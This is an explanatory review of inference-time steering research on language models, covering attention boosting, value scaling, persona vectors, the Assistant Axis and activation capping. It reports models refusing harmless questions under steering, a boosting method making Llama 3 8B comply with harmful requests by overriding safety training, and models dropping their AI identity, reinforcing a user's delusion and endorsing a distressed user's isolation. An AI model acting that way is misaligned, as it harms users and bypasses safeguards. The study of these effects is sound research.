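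SpotLight intervenes more lightly, so it can steer all heads without searching for the right ones. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested it on IFEval with seven models of 3 to 72 billion weights. It raised the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction by 5 to 11 percentage points, for example from 42 to 51 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of harder writing tasks, SpotLight also helped with constraints on topic, language style and sentiment, but not with requests to be helpful or supportive. An extreme attention target made the text incoherent. A moderately high one made models refuse harmless questions when the marked instruction was about refusing harmful ones.

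Zhang and colleagues found that steering all heads hurts performance, while Venkateswaran and Contractor found that it works best. The difference in steering strength probably explains most of this apparent disagreement. The model can still use the rest of the prompt when an instruction gets a tenth of the attention in every head, but not when it gets nine tenths.

Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama 3 8B. For the persona tasks, they told the model to answer as if it were seeking power or wealth, and for the emotion tasks, to sound angry, sad, joyful and so on. The table gives the success rates.

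| | Persona | Emotion | Avoiding toxic text | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 16 | 4 | 5 | 59 |
| Instruction only | 86 | 69 | 64 | 63 |
| With PASTA | 89 | 82 | 58 | 56 |
| With SpotLight | 79 | 93 | 58 | 58 |
| With InstABoost | 93 | 88 | 62 | 63 |

The plain instruction produces most of the effect. Boosting attention to it helps a lot with emotions, a little with personas (the gain of six or seven points is not much larger than the margin of error) and not at all with toxicity or factual questions, where the instruction hardly limits performance.

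The side effects mostly make answers less relevant. When asked to define art while sounding sad, a model steered by SpotLight with a target of 40 per cent wrote about its deep sadness and did not discuss art. With InstABoost, the model stayed on the question even at a multiplier of 19, but an AI judge's fluency score fell from 2, the maximum, to 1. Guardieiro and colleagues explain this with an idealised model in which the instruction and the rest of the prompt compete to determine the next step. With a bias of B, the rest of the prompt may need to be up to e^B times as influential to override the instruction. The bias also weakens harmless details that the answer needs, such as the question.

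### Scaling the value vectors instead

Software can also increase a token's influence by enlarging its value vectors without changing its attention weights. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents V-Steer, which does this. The method is meant for conflicts between the developer's system prompt and the user's message, such as when one asks for English and the other for French.

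V-Steer also uses the value vectors to decide where to act. For each head, it multiplies the attention weight, the value vector and the vocabulary row of the token the model is about to write to get the amount each instruction adds directly to that token's logit. In heads where the user's conflicting instruction adds more than the developer's, it multiplies the value vectors of the developer's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25.

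Within a single head, scaling value vectors differs from attention steering only in the length of the head's output. In the earlier example, the instruction had 0.10 of the attention. Multiplying its value vectors by 5 makes it count as 0.5, while the other tokens still count as 0.9 because nothing rescales them. These are the same proportions as the 0.36 and 0.64 from attention steering, so the output points the same way but is 1.4 times as long. Scaling value vectors is faster because software can edit the stored vectors once, after reading the prompt, while attention steering must rebuild the attention weights for every new token. Attention steering made Llama 3.1 8B 2.4 times as slow, but V-Steer slowed it by only about one per cent.

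When the developer's and user's instructions directly conflicted, two Llama models and a Qwen model followed the developer 4 to 18 per cent of the time without steering and 70 to 92 per cent of the time with V-Steer. Attention steering reached 58 to 79 per cent on the same test. Zeng and colleagues also show a milder conflict over style, in which the developer wants technical language and the user wants simple language. V-Steer moved probability from plain opening words to technical ones.

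The drop in performance depends on how much of the prompt the user marks. A crude version that weakens the whole user message lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, from 66 to 58. With gentler weakening, the score was 64, and the model followed the developer's instructions 61 per cent of the time, up from 7 per cent.

### Keeping a persona in force

Language models often stop following a persona instruction partway through a conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. The 100 prompts set things such as a character, a language or an answer format. At every round the researchers asked one copy a test question and scored the reply with a program, for instance by the probability that it was in French.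 Within eight rounds the model had drifted well away from its own instruction and begun to follow its partner's.

The researchers suspected that the model's attention to the system prompt was fading. In one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B, the share going to the system prompt dropped at each new turn and stayed roughly level within a turn. Split-softmax counters this by replacing the prompt's share p with p raised to a power k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.32 and a share of 0.01 becomes 0.10, so the relative boost grows as attention fades. The model followed its instructions better with this method, but its MMLU score fell somewhat. Split-softmax was also compared with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, at settings where both lowered the MMLU score equally. Split-softmax worked better in early rounds and repetition worked better in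 later ones. That comparison used only one prompt from each of the five categories, so it is weak evidence about characters in particular.

SpotLight found a similar pattern for rules about format. Over five turns, accuracy fell by 18 per cent on average without steering and by 9 per cent with it. Repeating the rules at every turn cut the loss from about 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. Newer models still drift from their instructions as a conversation goes on. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a system prompt asking Qwen3-8B to include a given concept succeeded in 91 per cent of replies at the start and 71 per cent after 20 turns.

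### Boosting function words

If attention to a token mattered in itself, increasing attention to words that help hold sentences together might improve a model. Dangal and Shakya tried this in July 2026. They had measured how attention falls with distance over spans of 5 to 100 tokens, and wondered whether function words, such as articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, act as relays that carry context forward. Their relay-aware attention adds a bias to the attention scores of these words in every head and layer. At the largest bias, 2.0, average attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16 to 24 per cent, so the intervention did change the attention weights.

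GPT-2 and Llama 1B did not improve significantly at any distance, and Llama 3B got worse by up to five points. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but lost 0.3 at 40 to 90, for an overall change of about zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's processing but does not drive it.

This result is weaker than the headline suggests. Both Llama models had only two random seeds, and the largest loss in Llama 3B came from a bias of 0.1, which multiplies weights by only 1.1. A loss that large from such a small change may well be noise, and Dangal and Shakya themselves call it preliminary. They checked the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although much of the null result concerns distances of 40 to 90. They also report the outcome as a change in "degradation", which they define from attention weights, without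 specifying how they scored the models' predictions. All the models were small and had no training in following instructions.

### Why instructions respond and function words do not

Arithmetic explains some of the difference. Boosting tokens raises their share of attention by taking it from other tokens, and function words are everywhere. A bias of 2.0 multiplies weights by 7.4 before normalisation, which would take an instruction from 10 per cent of a head's attention to 45. Attention to function words rose by only about a fifth. In a single head, a rise that small would require the boosted tokens to hold around 80 per cent of the attention already. This is a rough guide, because the published figures are averages over many heads, but it suggests that the bias mostly moved attention from some function words to others. The lack of instruction training does not explain the difference, because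 PASTA successfully steered LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, which had none either.

The effect of raising a token's attention weight also depends on what information the token carries. "Answer in JSON" contains information that the rest of the prompt lacks and that the right reply depends on. A comma or a "the" rarely does, and common words tend to have shorter value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT. Multiplying a weight cannot add information that the value vector doesn't have. An instruction also tends to compete with other text in the prompt, such as a long biography that can lead the model to write a summary instead. Taking weight from that text helps the instruction, but function words have no such competing text.

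Dangal and Shakya attribute the benefit of function words to what the model computes at them. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment they offer as evidence supports it only weakly. Inserting commas at clause boundaries helped more than boosting the existing ones. However, in GPT-2 the inserted commas lowered the probability of the right word at a distance of 80 tokens. Random words lowered it more (by 0.029 against 0.007), but they were also inserted at random places rather than at clause boundaries. The commas clearly improved the ranking of the right word only in Llama 3B.

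### What a successful boost shows

If boosting attention to an instruction changes a model's reply, then attention to the instruction can affect the reply. This doesn't show that the model disobeyed before because it paid the instruction too little attention. Guardieiro and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B harmful requests along with an instruction to comply. The instruction alone never worked, but with InstABoost the model complied 59 per cent of the time. The model's training is a better explanation for its earlier refusals than inattention. Its developers had trained it to refuse, and the boost was strong enough to override that training.

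Failed replies often give an instruction at least as much attention as successful ones, so a failure doesn't by itself show that attention was too low. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) gave seven models maths problems with extra constraints, and the failed replies gave more attention to the constraints than the successful ones, especially towards the end. *Semantic Gravity Wells*, which studied "do not" instructions, found almost the same attention in failures and successes, and traced the failures to the last layers. There the attention heads made the forbidden word less likely and the MLPs made it more likely. In the failures, the MLPs' effect was stronger and the heads' effect was weaker. A large enough boost to attention might still fix such a failure by outweighing the MLPs.

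Ideally, an intervention would also raise attention only to a level the model reaches on its own. For persona drift, that would mean recording the share of attention the system prompt gets in the first round, restoring exactly that share in the eighth, and seeing whether the persona comes back. None of these studies did this. Li and colleagues saw attention and obedience fall together, but they measured attention in the 7B model and obedience in the 70B one, and they present the link as a hypothesis. *DIAL* (2026) treats the link as established, citing falling attention as the reason instructions fade, but its own experiments test a way of keeping instructions in force rather than the cause.

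V-Steer comes closest to a diagnosis because it measures what each instruction contributed to the original output before it changes anything. But steering every head worked as well as steering only the selected heads, with 84 against 83.5 per cent obedience on one test and a point or so more on the others. Steering every head also made replies collapse into repetition 14 times as often, though only in 0.3 per cent of cases. Selecting heads therefore helps avoid damage, but the result is not evidence that the selected heads caused the original failure. Zeng and colleagues leave that question to future work.

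## Steering vectors for style and persona

Attention steering can only strengthen an instruction that is already in the prompt. A steering vector can make replies more formal or more anxious without any such instruction. Researchers use prompts to compute the vector beforehand, then add it to the model's activations. In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that adding the difference between a model's activations for two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", could control the sentiment and topic of its text. Later researchers averaged activations over many replies instead of using a single pair of prompts.

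### Building the vector

Most recent work on personas uses the "persona vectors" procedure, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the Big Five personality traits, with a separate vector for each end of a trait, such as "outgoing" and "solitary".

They start from a written description of the trait. A strong language model turns the description into five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair asking for the trait and the other discouraging it. It also writes 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, half for building the vector and half for testing it, and a rubric for scoring replies from 0 to 100. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt while software records its activations. Averaging the activations over all the tokens of a reply gives one list of numbers per reply at each layer.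 Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the steering vector at a given layer as

$$v=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h(x)$$

where h(x) is the averaged activation for reply x, D⁺ is the set of replies that show the trait, and D⁻ is the set of replies that don't.

Suppose activations have three entries and the trait is formality. The model answers a question about the weather and a question about a refund, each once formally and once casually.

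| Question | Formal reply | Casual reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | (4, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 3) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Refund | (3, 5, 2) | (2, 5, 0) | (1, 0, 2) |
| Mean | (3.5, 3, 2.5) | (1.5, 3, 1.5) | (2, 0, 1) |

The steering vector is (2, 0, 1). The second entry is 0 because it depends on the topic, and the formal and casual replies answer the same questions. Any other consistent difference between the two sets stays in the vector. If the formal replies are also longer, the vector combines formality and length, and the arithmetic can't separate them.

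*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that the mean of the differences is the constant shift that brings casual activations closest, in average squared distance, to their formal partners. In the example, the mean, (2, 0, 1), is a squared distance of 2 from each of the two differences. The weather question's difference, (3, 0, 0), is 0 from itself and 8 from the other, an average of 4. The proof covers only the average, so the shift may suit some individual replies badly.

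Im and Li also compared the mean with two other methods on a Llama chat model with seven billion weights. The first takes the direction in which the differences vary most, and the second takes the direction that a trained classifier uses to tell the two sets apart. The mean did best on all seven behaviours tested. On refusal, the model steered with the mean chose the intended answer 90 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for the first method and 80 per cent for the second. The first method does badly because the direction of greatest variation need not be the direction from one set to the other. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the differences wouldn't vary at all and the method would find no direction. The questions were multiple choice with two options, a much narrower test than keeping a tone through a whole reply.

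### Choosing a layer and a strength

The recipe yields a vector for every layer, and researchers mostly choose among them by testing them. For each trait, Zeng, Emami and Choi tried five layers at six steering strengths from 0 to 2.5, which took roughly ten hours or more on one graphics processor. The best layers were in the middle or later part of the model, most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

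Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, shorten the search by calculating how well each layer separates the two sets of activations:

$$\text{Fisher ratio}=\frac{(\mu_+-\mu_-)^2}{\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2}$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each set's positions along the steering direction. If one layer has means of 2 and −1 and variances of 1 and 2, its ratio is 9/3, or 3. A layer with means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.2 each has a lower ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5. Like a probe, the ratio measures only how easy the trait is to read, so researchers still have to test the layer by steering.

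While the model writes, the software then replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

at each token, where α is the steering strength. Take the prompt "The food was" again, with an activation of (1, 2, 1) at "was", and suppose the chosen layer is the last one, so that the logits follow directly.

| Token | Its row | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
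| delicious | (0, 1, 1) | 21.2% | 64.4% | 66.2% | 26.5% |
| good | (0, 1, 0) | 21.2% | 23.7% | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| yummy | (−1, 1, 0) | 57.5% | 8.7% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| exquisite | (1, −1, 1) | 0.1% | 3.2% | 24.4% | 72.1% |

Multiplying the vector by each row gives 1, 0, −2 and 3, and steering adds α times these numbers to the four logits. At the last layer, a steering vector therefore acts as a logit bias on every word in the vocabulary at once (ignoring a rescaling that real models apply just before this step). Unlike temperature, it can change the ranking of the words, and it does so without anyone having to list the formal ones. At an earlier layer, the change also passes through the remaining layers, whose response depends on the context, so the same vector might favour "exquisite" in a restaurant review and "Yours faithfully" at the end of a letter.

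The number α means little by itself, because vectors and activations differ in length from model to model. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, therefore express the strength as a share λ of the activation's own length:

$$h'=h+\lambda\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

In the toy example, α = 1 gives λ = 0.91, so the push is nearly as long as the activation. Pushes used on real models are smaller. Zai and colleagues kept λ between −0.5 and 0.3 in Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion weights each, and between −0.05 and 0.05 in Gemma 3 4B. They raised the strength step by step and stopped when the model failed to complete a questionnaire in more than a fifth of runs.

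### The same change as a bias term

Steering is supposed to leave the weights alone, but for a constant vector the difference is a matter of bookkeeping. An MLP finishes by multiplying its internal numbers, a, by a table of trained weights, W. In GPT-2 and some other models it then adds a bias term, b, a trained list that is the same for every input. With a steering vector added after the layer, the sum is

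old activation + attention output + (Wa + b) + αv

and moving one bracket gives

old activation + attention output + (Wa + [b + αv])

Replacing b with b + αv in the model's file therefore has exactly the same effect as steering. If b is (0.1, −0.2, 0), v is (2, 0, 1) and α is 1, the new bias term is (2.1, −0.2, 1). If a model has no bias terms, a developer can add one that starts at zero. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) describes GPT-2's output biases as constant additions to the residual stream. A steered model is thus an ordinary model with a few thousand of its several billion weights changed, and anyone could save and share it without steering software.

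How closely a bias term matches a steering vector depends on where the bias is added. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compares a steering vector with a bias added inside a block, before the block's nonlinear step. The nonlinear step can shrink or cancel the bias's effect, whereas a steering vector can move the activation in any direction.

The match between a steering vector and a bias term also depends on the vector being constant. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that adding a freely chosen vector to the MLP's output can have the same effect as adding one to the layer's full activation, but that the two places differ once the vector's size or direction depends on the input. If an MLP's output were always zero, a vector calculated from that output could never vary, while one calculated from the full activation could. Steering only the reply's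 tokens, which Im and Li say researchers often do, matches a bias term at those tokens but not at the prompt's.

### The Assistant Axis

Developers train a chat model to answer as a helpful AI assistant, so it has a persona before any user assigns one. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues used the recipe to find where that default persona lies among the others a model can play.

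They worked with three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With Claude's help, they wrote 275 roles, some human and some not, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Asking every question under each prompt gave 1,200 answers per role. They collected another 1,200 from the model as itself, using instructions such as "Respond as yourself" or no system prompt.

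A judge model sorted the answers by whether they showed the role fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues dropped the answers that didn't show the role, then averaged the middle-layer activations of the full and partial answers separately. A single role, such as a robot, could therefore yield two vectors. This produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

Lu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions covered 70 per cent of the variation among the roles, which is very few given that each activation has thousands of numbers. However, that figure describes only differences between roles. On ordinary chat replies, the same directions covered 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations,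 and the researchers suspect that much of the rest concerns content and grammar.

In all three models, the main direction ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to evaluators, consultants and analysts at the other. The order of the roles along it correlated above 0.92 between any two models. The default assistant was only 3 per cent of the way in from one end of this direction, but somewhere in the middle of each of the next nine. The second and third directions were less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second seemed to run from collective characters such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, and in Gemma it ran from informal roles to systematic ones.

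Lu and colleagues steered with the Assistant Axis, which they defined as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average activation of the fully played roles. They chose it over the main direction because the main direction might separate the roles differently in another model. At the middle layer, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.71 in every model (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Traits such as "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible" lay towards the assistant end, and "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" towards the other.

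### Steering along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour using 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. An unsteered model usually accepts such a role but still calls itself an AI. They added a multiple of the axis to the middle layer's activations at every token and asked questions such as "Who are you?".

Steering away from the assistant end of the direction made all three models more likely to drop the AI identity. Qwen tended to claim a human life. In the role of an economist, it named Alibaba as its maker without steering, but said it was born in São Paulo when steered. Gemma preferred nonhuman identities, and Llama took on human and nonhuman identities about equally often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma also began to write mystical, theatrical prose, whatever role they were given. No strength was found that would count as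 the opposite of an assistant in every model.

Steering models towards the assistant persona made them less likely to give harmful advice when playing a role. They mostly still engaged with the question and turned it to something harmless. Some models also refused outright slightly more often.

Part of the axis seems to exist before assistant training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions, which have learned to continue text but have had no assistant training. They collected 400 continuations of openings such as "My job is to" at each steering strength. When steered towards the assistant end, the models wrote more often as therapists or consultants and much less often as people with a religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves as friendly and helpful more often. Gemma's speakers became less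 energetic and anxious, and Llama's less creative and curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters in the original training text, and that its identity as an AI is added later.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar contrast between assistant and roleplay replies, but uses it only as a measuring scale and warns against treating it as the one true direction. The study steered with features, which are recurring patterns that a separate network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from activations. Strengthening some features that were almost inactive when the model answered as an assistant still moved it along the scale. So a component that can change the persona need not be one that was maintaining it.

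### Drift and activation capping

The axis can also be used to measure activations without steering the model. An activation's position on the axis is its dot product with the axis vector scaled to length one.

Lu and colleagues recorded this position through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional support, and the nature of AI. The models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved steadily away from it when the subject was emotional support or the nature of AI. This happened in all three models, whichever of the three language models played the user. The earlier research on Llama 2 had shown a model losing a character assigned by its system prompt, whereas these models lost their default character.

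The user's latest message predicted between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The position therefore seems to depend more on the latest message than on carry-over from earlier turns. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model in its assistant persona. Demands that it reflect on its own nature, requests for a particular literary voice and disclosures of distress moved it away from that persona.

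A model's distance from the assistant persona is only a rough predictor of harmful answers. In a further test, models that had moved farther from the assistant in their first reply were more likely to answer a harmful question in their second, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the "angel" and "demon" personas were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

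To hold a model in place, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. It applies the formula

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

where v is the axis with length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activation on it, and τ is a floor. Suppose v is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the floor is 1 and the activation is (1, 2, −0.5). Its position is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is 0.8 too low. The software adds 0.8 times v and gets (1.48, 2, 0.14), whose position is exactly 1. An activation of (3, 2, 1) has a position of 2.6 and stays as it is. Ordinary steering would push both activations equally. Because capping acts on one and not the other, no fixed bias term could reproduce it.

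Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the positions in their 912,000 recorded replies, and capped neighbouring layers together, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to prompts that assigned harmful personas fell by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall, and a few settings raised some of them slightly. They chose the settings using these same measures, so the gain might be smaller on new tests.

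Lu and colleagues also replayed several conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a theory of machine consciousness, and Qwen eventually told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, Qwen hedged and did not reinforce the delusion. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to withdraw from everyone, while the capped model suggested that the user seek out other people. The replays kept the user's original messages, though a real user would have answered the new replies differently. The models were not the strongest of their time, and Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off. They add that treating the assistant as a single linear direction is probably too simple.

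### Personality sliders

People often describe a steering vector as a slider because its strength is a number. Feng and colleagues tested the effects of their vectors at different strengths. The table gives the average score for a trait, from 0 to 100, as judged by another language model.

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23 | 45 | 85 | 98 |
| Nervous | 7 | 13 | 46 | 97 |
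| Calm | 55 | 96 | 97 | 96 |
| Dependable | 69 | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| Self-interested | 5 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

Steering can adjust how "outgoing" or "nervous" the model seems by degrees, although the steps are uneven. The model is already calm and dependable, so steering can only reduce those traits. It barely changes "self-interested" in either direction, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) also found little effect on traits that were already near the end of the scale. This is partly a limit of measurement, since a score of 96 has almost no room to rise even if the text keeps changing.

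Zeng, Emami and Choi studied the same pattern across 53 traits, from sarcasm to clinical empathy. They called a trait "natural" if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added little, and "steerable" if it started lower and steering added at least ten points. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one resisted steering. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and five resisted. All nine task-related traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Steering changed exaggeration the most in both. They argue that the vectors are more useful for showing what training has made habitual than for controlling the model. These results are rough, because gpt-oss-20b judged its own replies as well as Qwen's, and the study did not check whether random vectors of the same length would also change the scores.

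A slider also needs limits. Hoppe and colleagues set the upper limit for each trait at the strength with the highest trait score, provided that perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for a language model to predict, rose by less than half and scores on standard tests fell by less than a quarter. Within those limits, extraversion and the other traits they plotted rose steadily with strength. But their plots leave out every setting that broke the perplexity limit, so they don't show the part of the range where a slider would fail. The replies were also at most 20 tokens long, too short to show whether a persona lasts for a paragraph.

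Of several interventions tested on small Llama models in *The Steerable Self*, adding a vector gave the most consistent response in both directions, and it raised trait scores by about 25 per cent at the best layer. But strengthening a trait can make conversation sound unnatural. People who read dialogues by steered Llama models in Cho, Kim and Cheong's *FATE-5* (2026) could usually tell which speaker had more of a trait, but rated the dialogues' naturalness at only 20 out of 100. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), an explicit description of a personality in the prompt consistently overrode the vector.

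### Combining several traits

With one slider per trait, a user might set a whole personality by adding the vectors together:

$$h'=h+\alpha_1v_1+\alpha_2v_2+\dots$$

This works cleanly only if the vectors don't overlap. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that if two vectors of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.7, a push of 1 along the first is also a push of 0.7 along the second. For example, if "outgoing" is (1, 0, 0) and "agreeable" is (0.7, 0.714, 0), adding "outgoing" alone moves the activation 0.7 along "agreeable".

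Adding 1.96 times the first vector and subtracting 1.37 times the second cancels the spillover. The result, (1, −0.98, 0), moves the activation by 1 towards "outgoing" and not at all towards "agreeable". But it is 1.4 times as long as the original push, so separating overlapping traits disturbs the activation more for the same effect.

Feng and colleagues claim that the problem is small in practice. They describe the Big Five directions as approximately orthogonal (close to right angles) and report that the vectors can be combined by ordinary addition and subtraction. Adding "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness on a questionnaire they had rewritten as everyday scenarios. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

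They also let the model read the situation before each reply and choose a steering strength from −2 to 2 for each trait. In one scenario, a food-truck owner with little time and a growing queue answered an invitation to join a trade association. The unsteered reply was composed, and the steered one sounded harried. Across six models, judges preferred the steered replies in 73 to 91 per cent of cases, mainly because they kept to the role better. On depth and relevance of content, the steered replies won only 48 to 61 per cent of comparisons.

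Feng and colleagues' data include exceptions to their claim of independence. The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" pointed partly the same way, perhaps because texts about anxious people also describe them as distracted. The researchers say such side effects remain predictable.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, measured the side effects. They steered Llama 3 8B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model up and down on each Big Five trait and had GPT-4o-mini score all five traits from 1 to 5. They then repeated the test with vectors forced to be exactly at right angles to each other. The table gives the difference between Llama's scores when steered up and when steered down. The largest possible difference is 4.

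| Trait steered | Change in it | Largest side effect | Change in it, overlap removed | Largest side effect, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | neuroticism −3.5 | 2.9 | neuroticism −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | neuroticism −2.9 | 2.9 | agreeableness +2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | neuroticism −3.1 | 3.0 | neuroticism −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | conscientiousness +2.8 | 3.7 | neuroticism −3.1 |
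| Neuroticism | 3.1 | agreeableness −3.1 | 3.2 | agreeableness −3.1 |

Steering towards openness lowered neuroticism more than it raised openness. Removing the overlap between the trait vectors barely helped, and the text became less fluent than in Bhandari and colleagues' earlier study. For example, the average fluency of replies steered towards extraversion fell from 4.9 to 3.8 under a milder version of the correction. *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, whose method the group built on, had already found that separating agreeableness from openness weakened the steering considerably.

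Vectors at right angles in one layer can still have overlapping effects, because every later layer transforms what they add. The judge may also connect the traits, as people do, and rate curious, sociable replies as less anxious. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering moves the model along a broader social axis. That would fit the result from base models, where steering towards the assistant made Gemma's speakers both friendlier and less anxious, though nobody has compared the two directions.

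The studies conflict less than their main claims suggest. Feng and colleagues checked mainly whether the intended traits moved in the intended direction, and adding two overlapping vectors would easily pass that test. Their subtraction result is better evidence because it moved two traits apart. Bhandari and colleagues checked how much the other traits moved. Together, the results suggest that a user can aim for a combination of traits but shouldn't expect to change one trait without moving the others.

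Zeng, Emami and Choi tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at layer 20, each at the maximum strength of 2.5. Both traits came through in 64 pairs, only one did in 67, and both fell sharply in 40. All 40 of those pairs consisted of two steerable traits, though natural traits are hard to dislodge in any case. Of the 120 pairs of steerable traits, only 35 combined well. Two equal vectors at right angles add up to a combined vector 1.4 times as long as either, so some of the failures may come from steering too strongly and not from a clash between the traits.

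Hoppe and colleagues trace failures of this kind to the way researchers train the vectors. Each vector comes from a classifier that distinguishes high-trait from low-trait text, and each acts at its own layer. Once the first vector changes the activations, later layers receive input unlike what their classifiers were trained on. Hoppe and colleagues therefore train each new classifier on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations already shifted by the earlier vectors at random strengths. These vectors could make Llama 3 8B extraverted, disagreeable and neurotic at once, while chaining independently trained vectors produced incoherent text before the traits had moved much. Because each vector depends on the ones trained before it, the vectors are less interchangeable.

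Zai and colleagues had a model play more than 2,100 fictional characters and scored each on eight tendencies from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as analytical thinking and openness to new possibilities. The theory has little scientific standing, and they used it only as a set of targets. They then built a vector for a pair of tendencies directly from the characters who scored highest and lowest on the two together, and calculated how much of it a weighted sum of the two tendencies' separate vectors could reproduce.

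For joint vectors of length one, the remainder after subtracting the weighted sum of the two single vectors had an average length of 0.38 in Llama, 0.35 in Qwen and 0.19 in Gemma. With single vectors for unrelated tendencies, the remainders were 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38. Because squared lengths add up, a remainder of 0.38 means that the sum accounts for about 86 per cent of the joint vector's squared length, and neither single vector contains the rest. Zai and colleagues did not test whether steering with the weighted sum changes a model's replies in the same way as steering with the joint vector.

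## How steering vectors compare with prompts and fine-tuning

Someone who wants formal replies can build a formality vector, write "Answer formally" in the prompt, or fine-tune the model by training it further on formal examples. The prompt is by far the easiest option, so a vector is worth building only if it works better or does something a prompt can't. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the replies are scored.

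### Scoring a steered reply

A vector can nearly always produce more of a trait if nobody minds what happens to the rest of the text. Most studies therefore have a second language model grade each reply on how strongly it shows the trait, how well it does what the user asked, and how fluent it is. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, used grades from 0 to 2 and combined them by harmonic mean:

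$$S=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{t}+\frac{1}{r}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

Here t, r and f are the grades for trait, request and fluency, and S is 0 if any of them is 0. Suppose the trait is formality and a user asks for a short review of a café.

| Reply | Trait | Request | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food was good and the staff were kind." | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| "The exquisite food was exquisitely exquisite, exquisite, exquisite." | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
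| "The food was excellent and the service most attentive." | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |

The second reply gets the judge's top score for formality but is useless. An ordinary average still gives it half marks, and gives even more to the first reply, which isn't formal at all. An ordinary average would therefore often give a good steering score to a model that hadn't been steered.

Real models break down in a similar way. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports a 20-turn test in which Qwen3-8B got stuck in repetition loops under an ordinary difference-of-means vector, the kind built with the recipe in the previous section. The share of its replies that were both fluent and on the target concept fell from 36 to 10 per cent.

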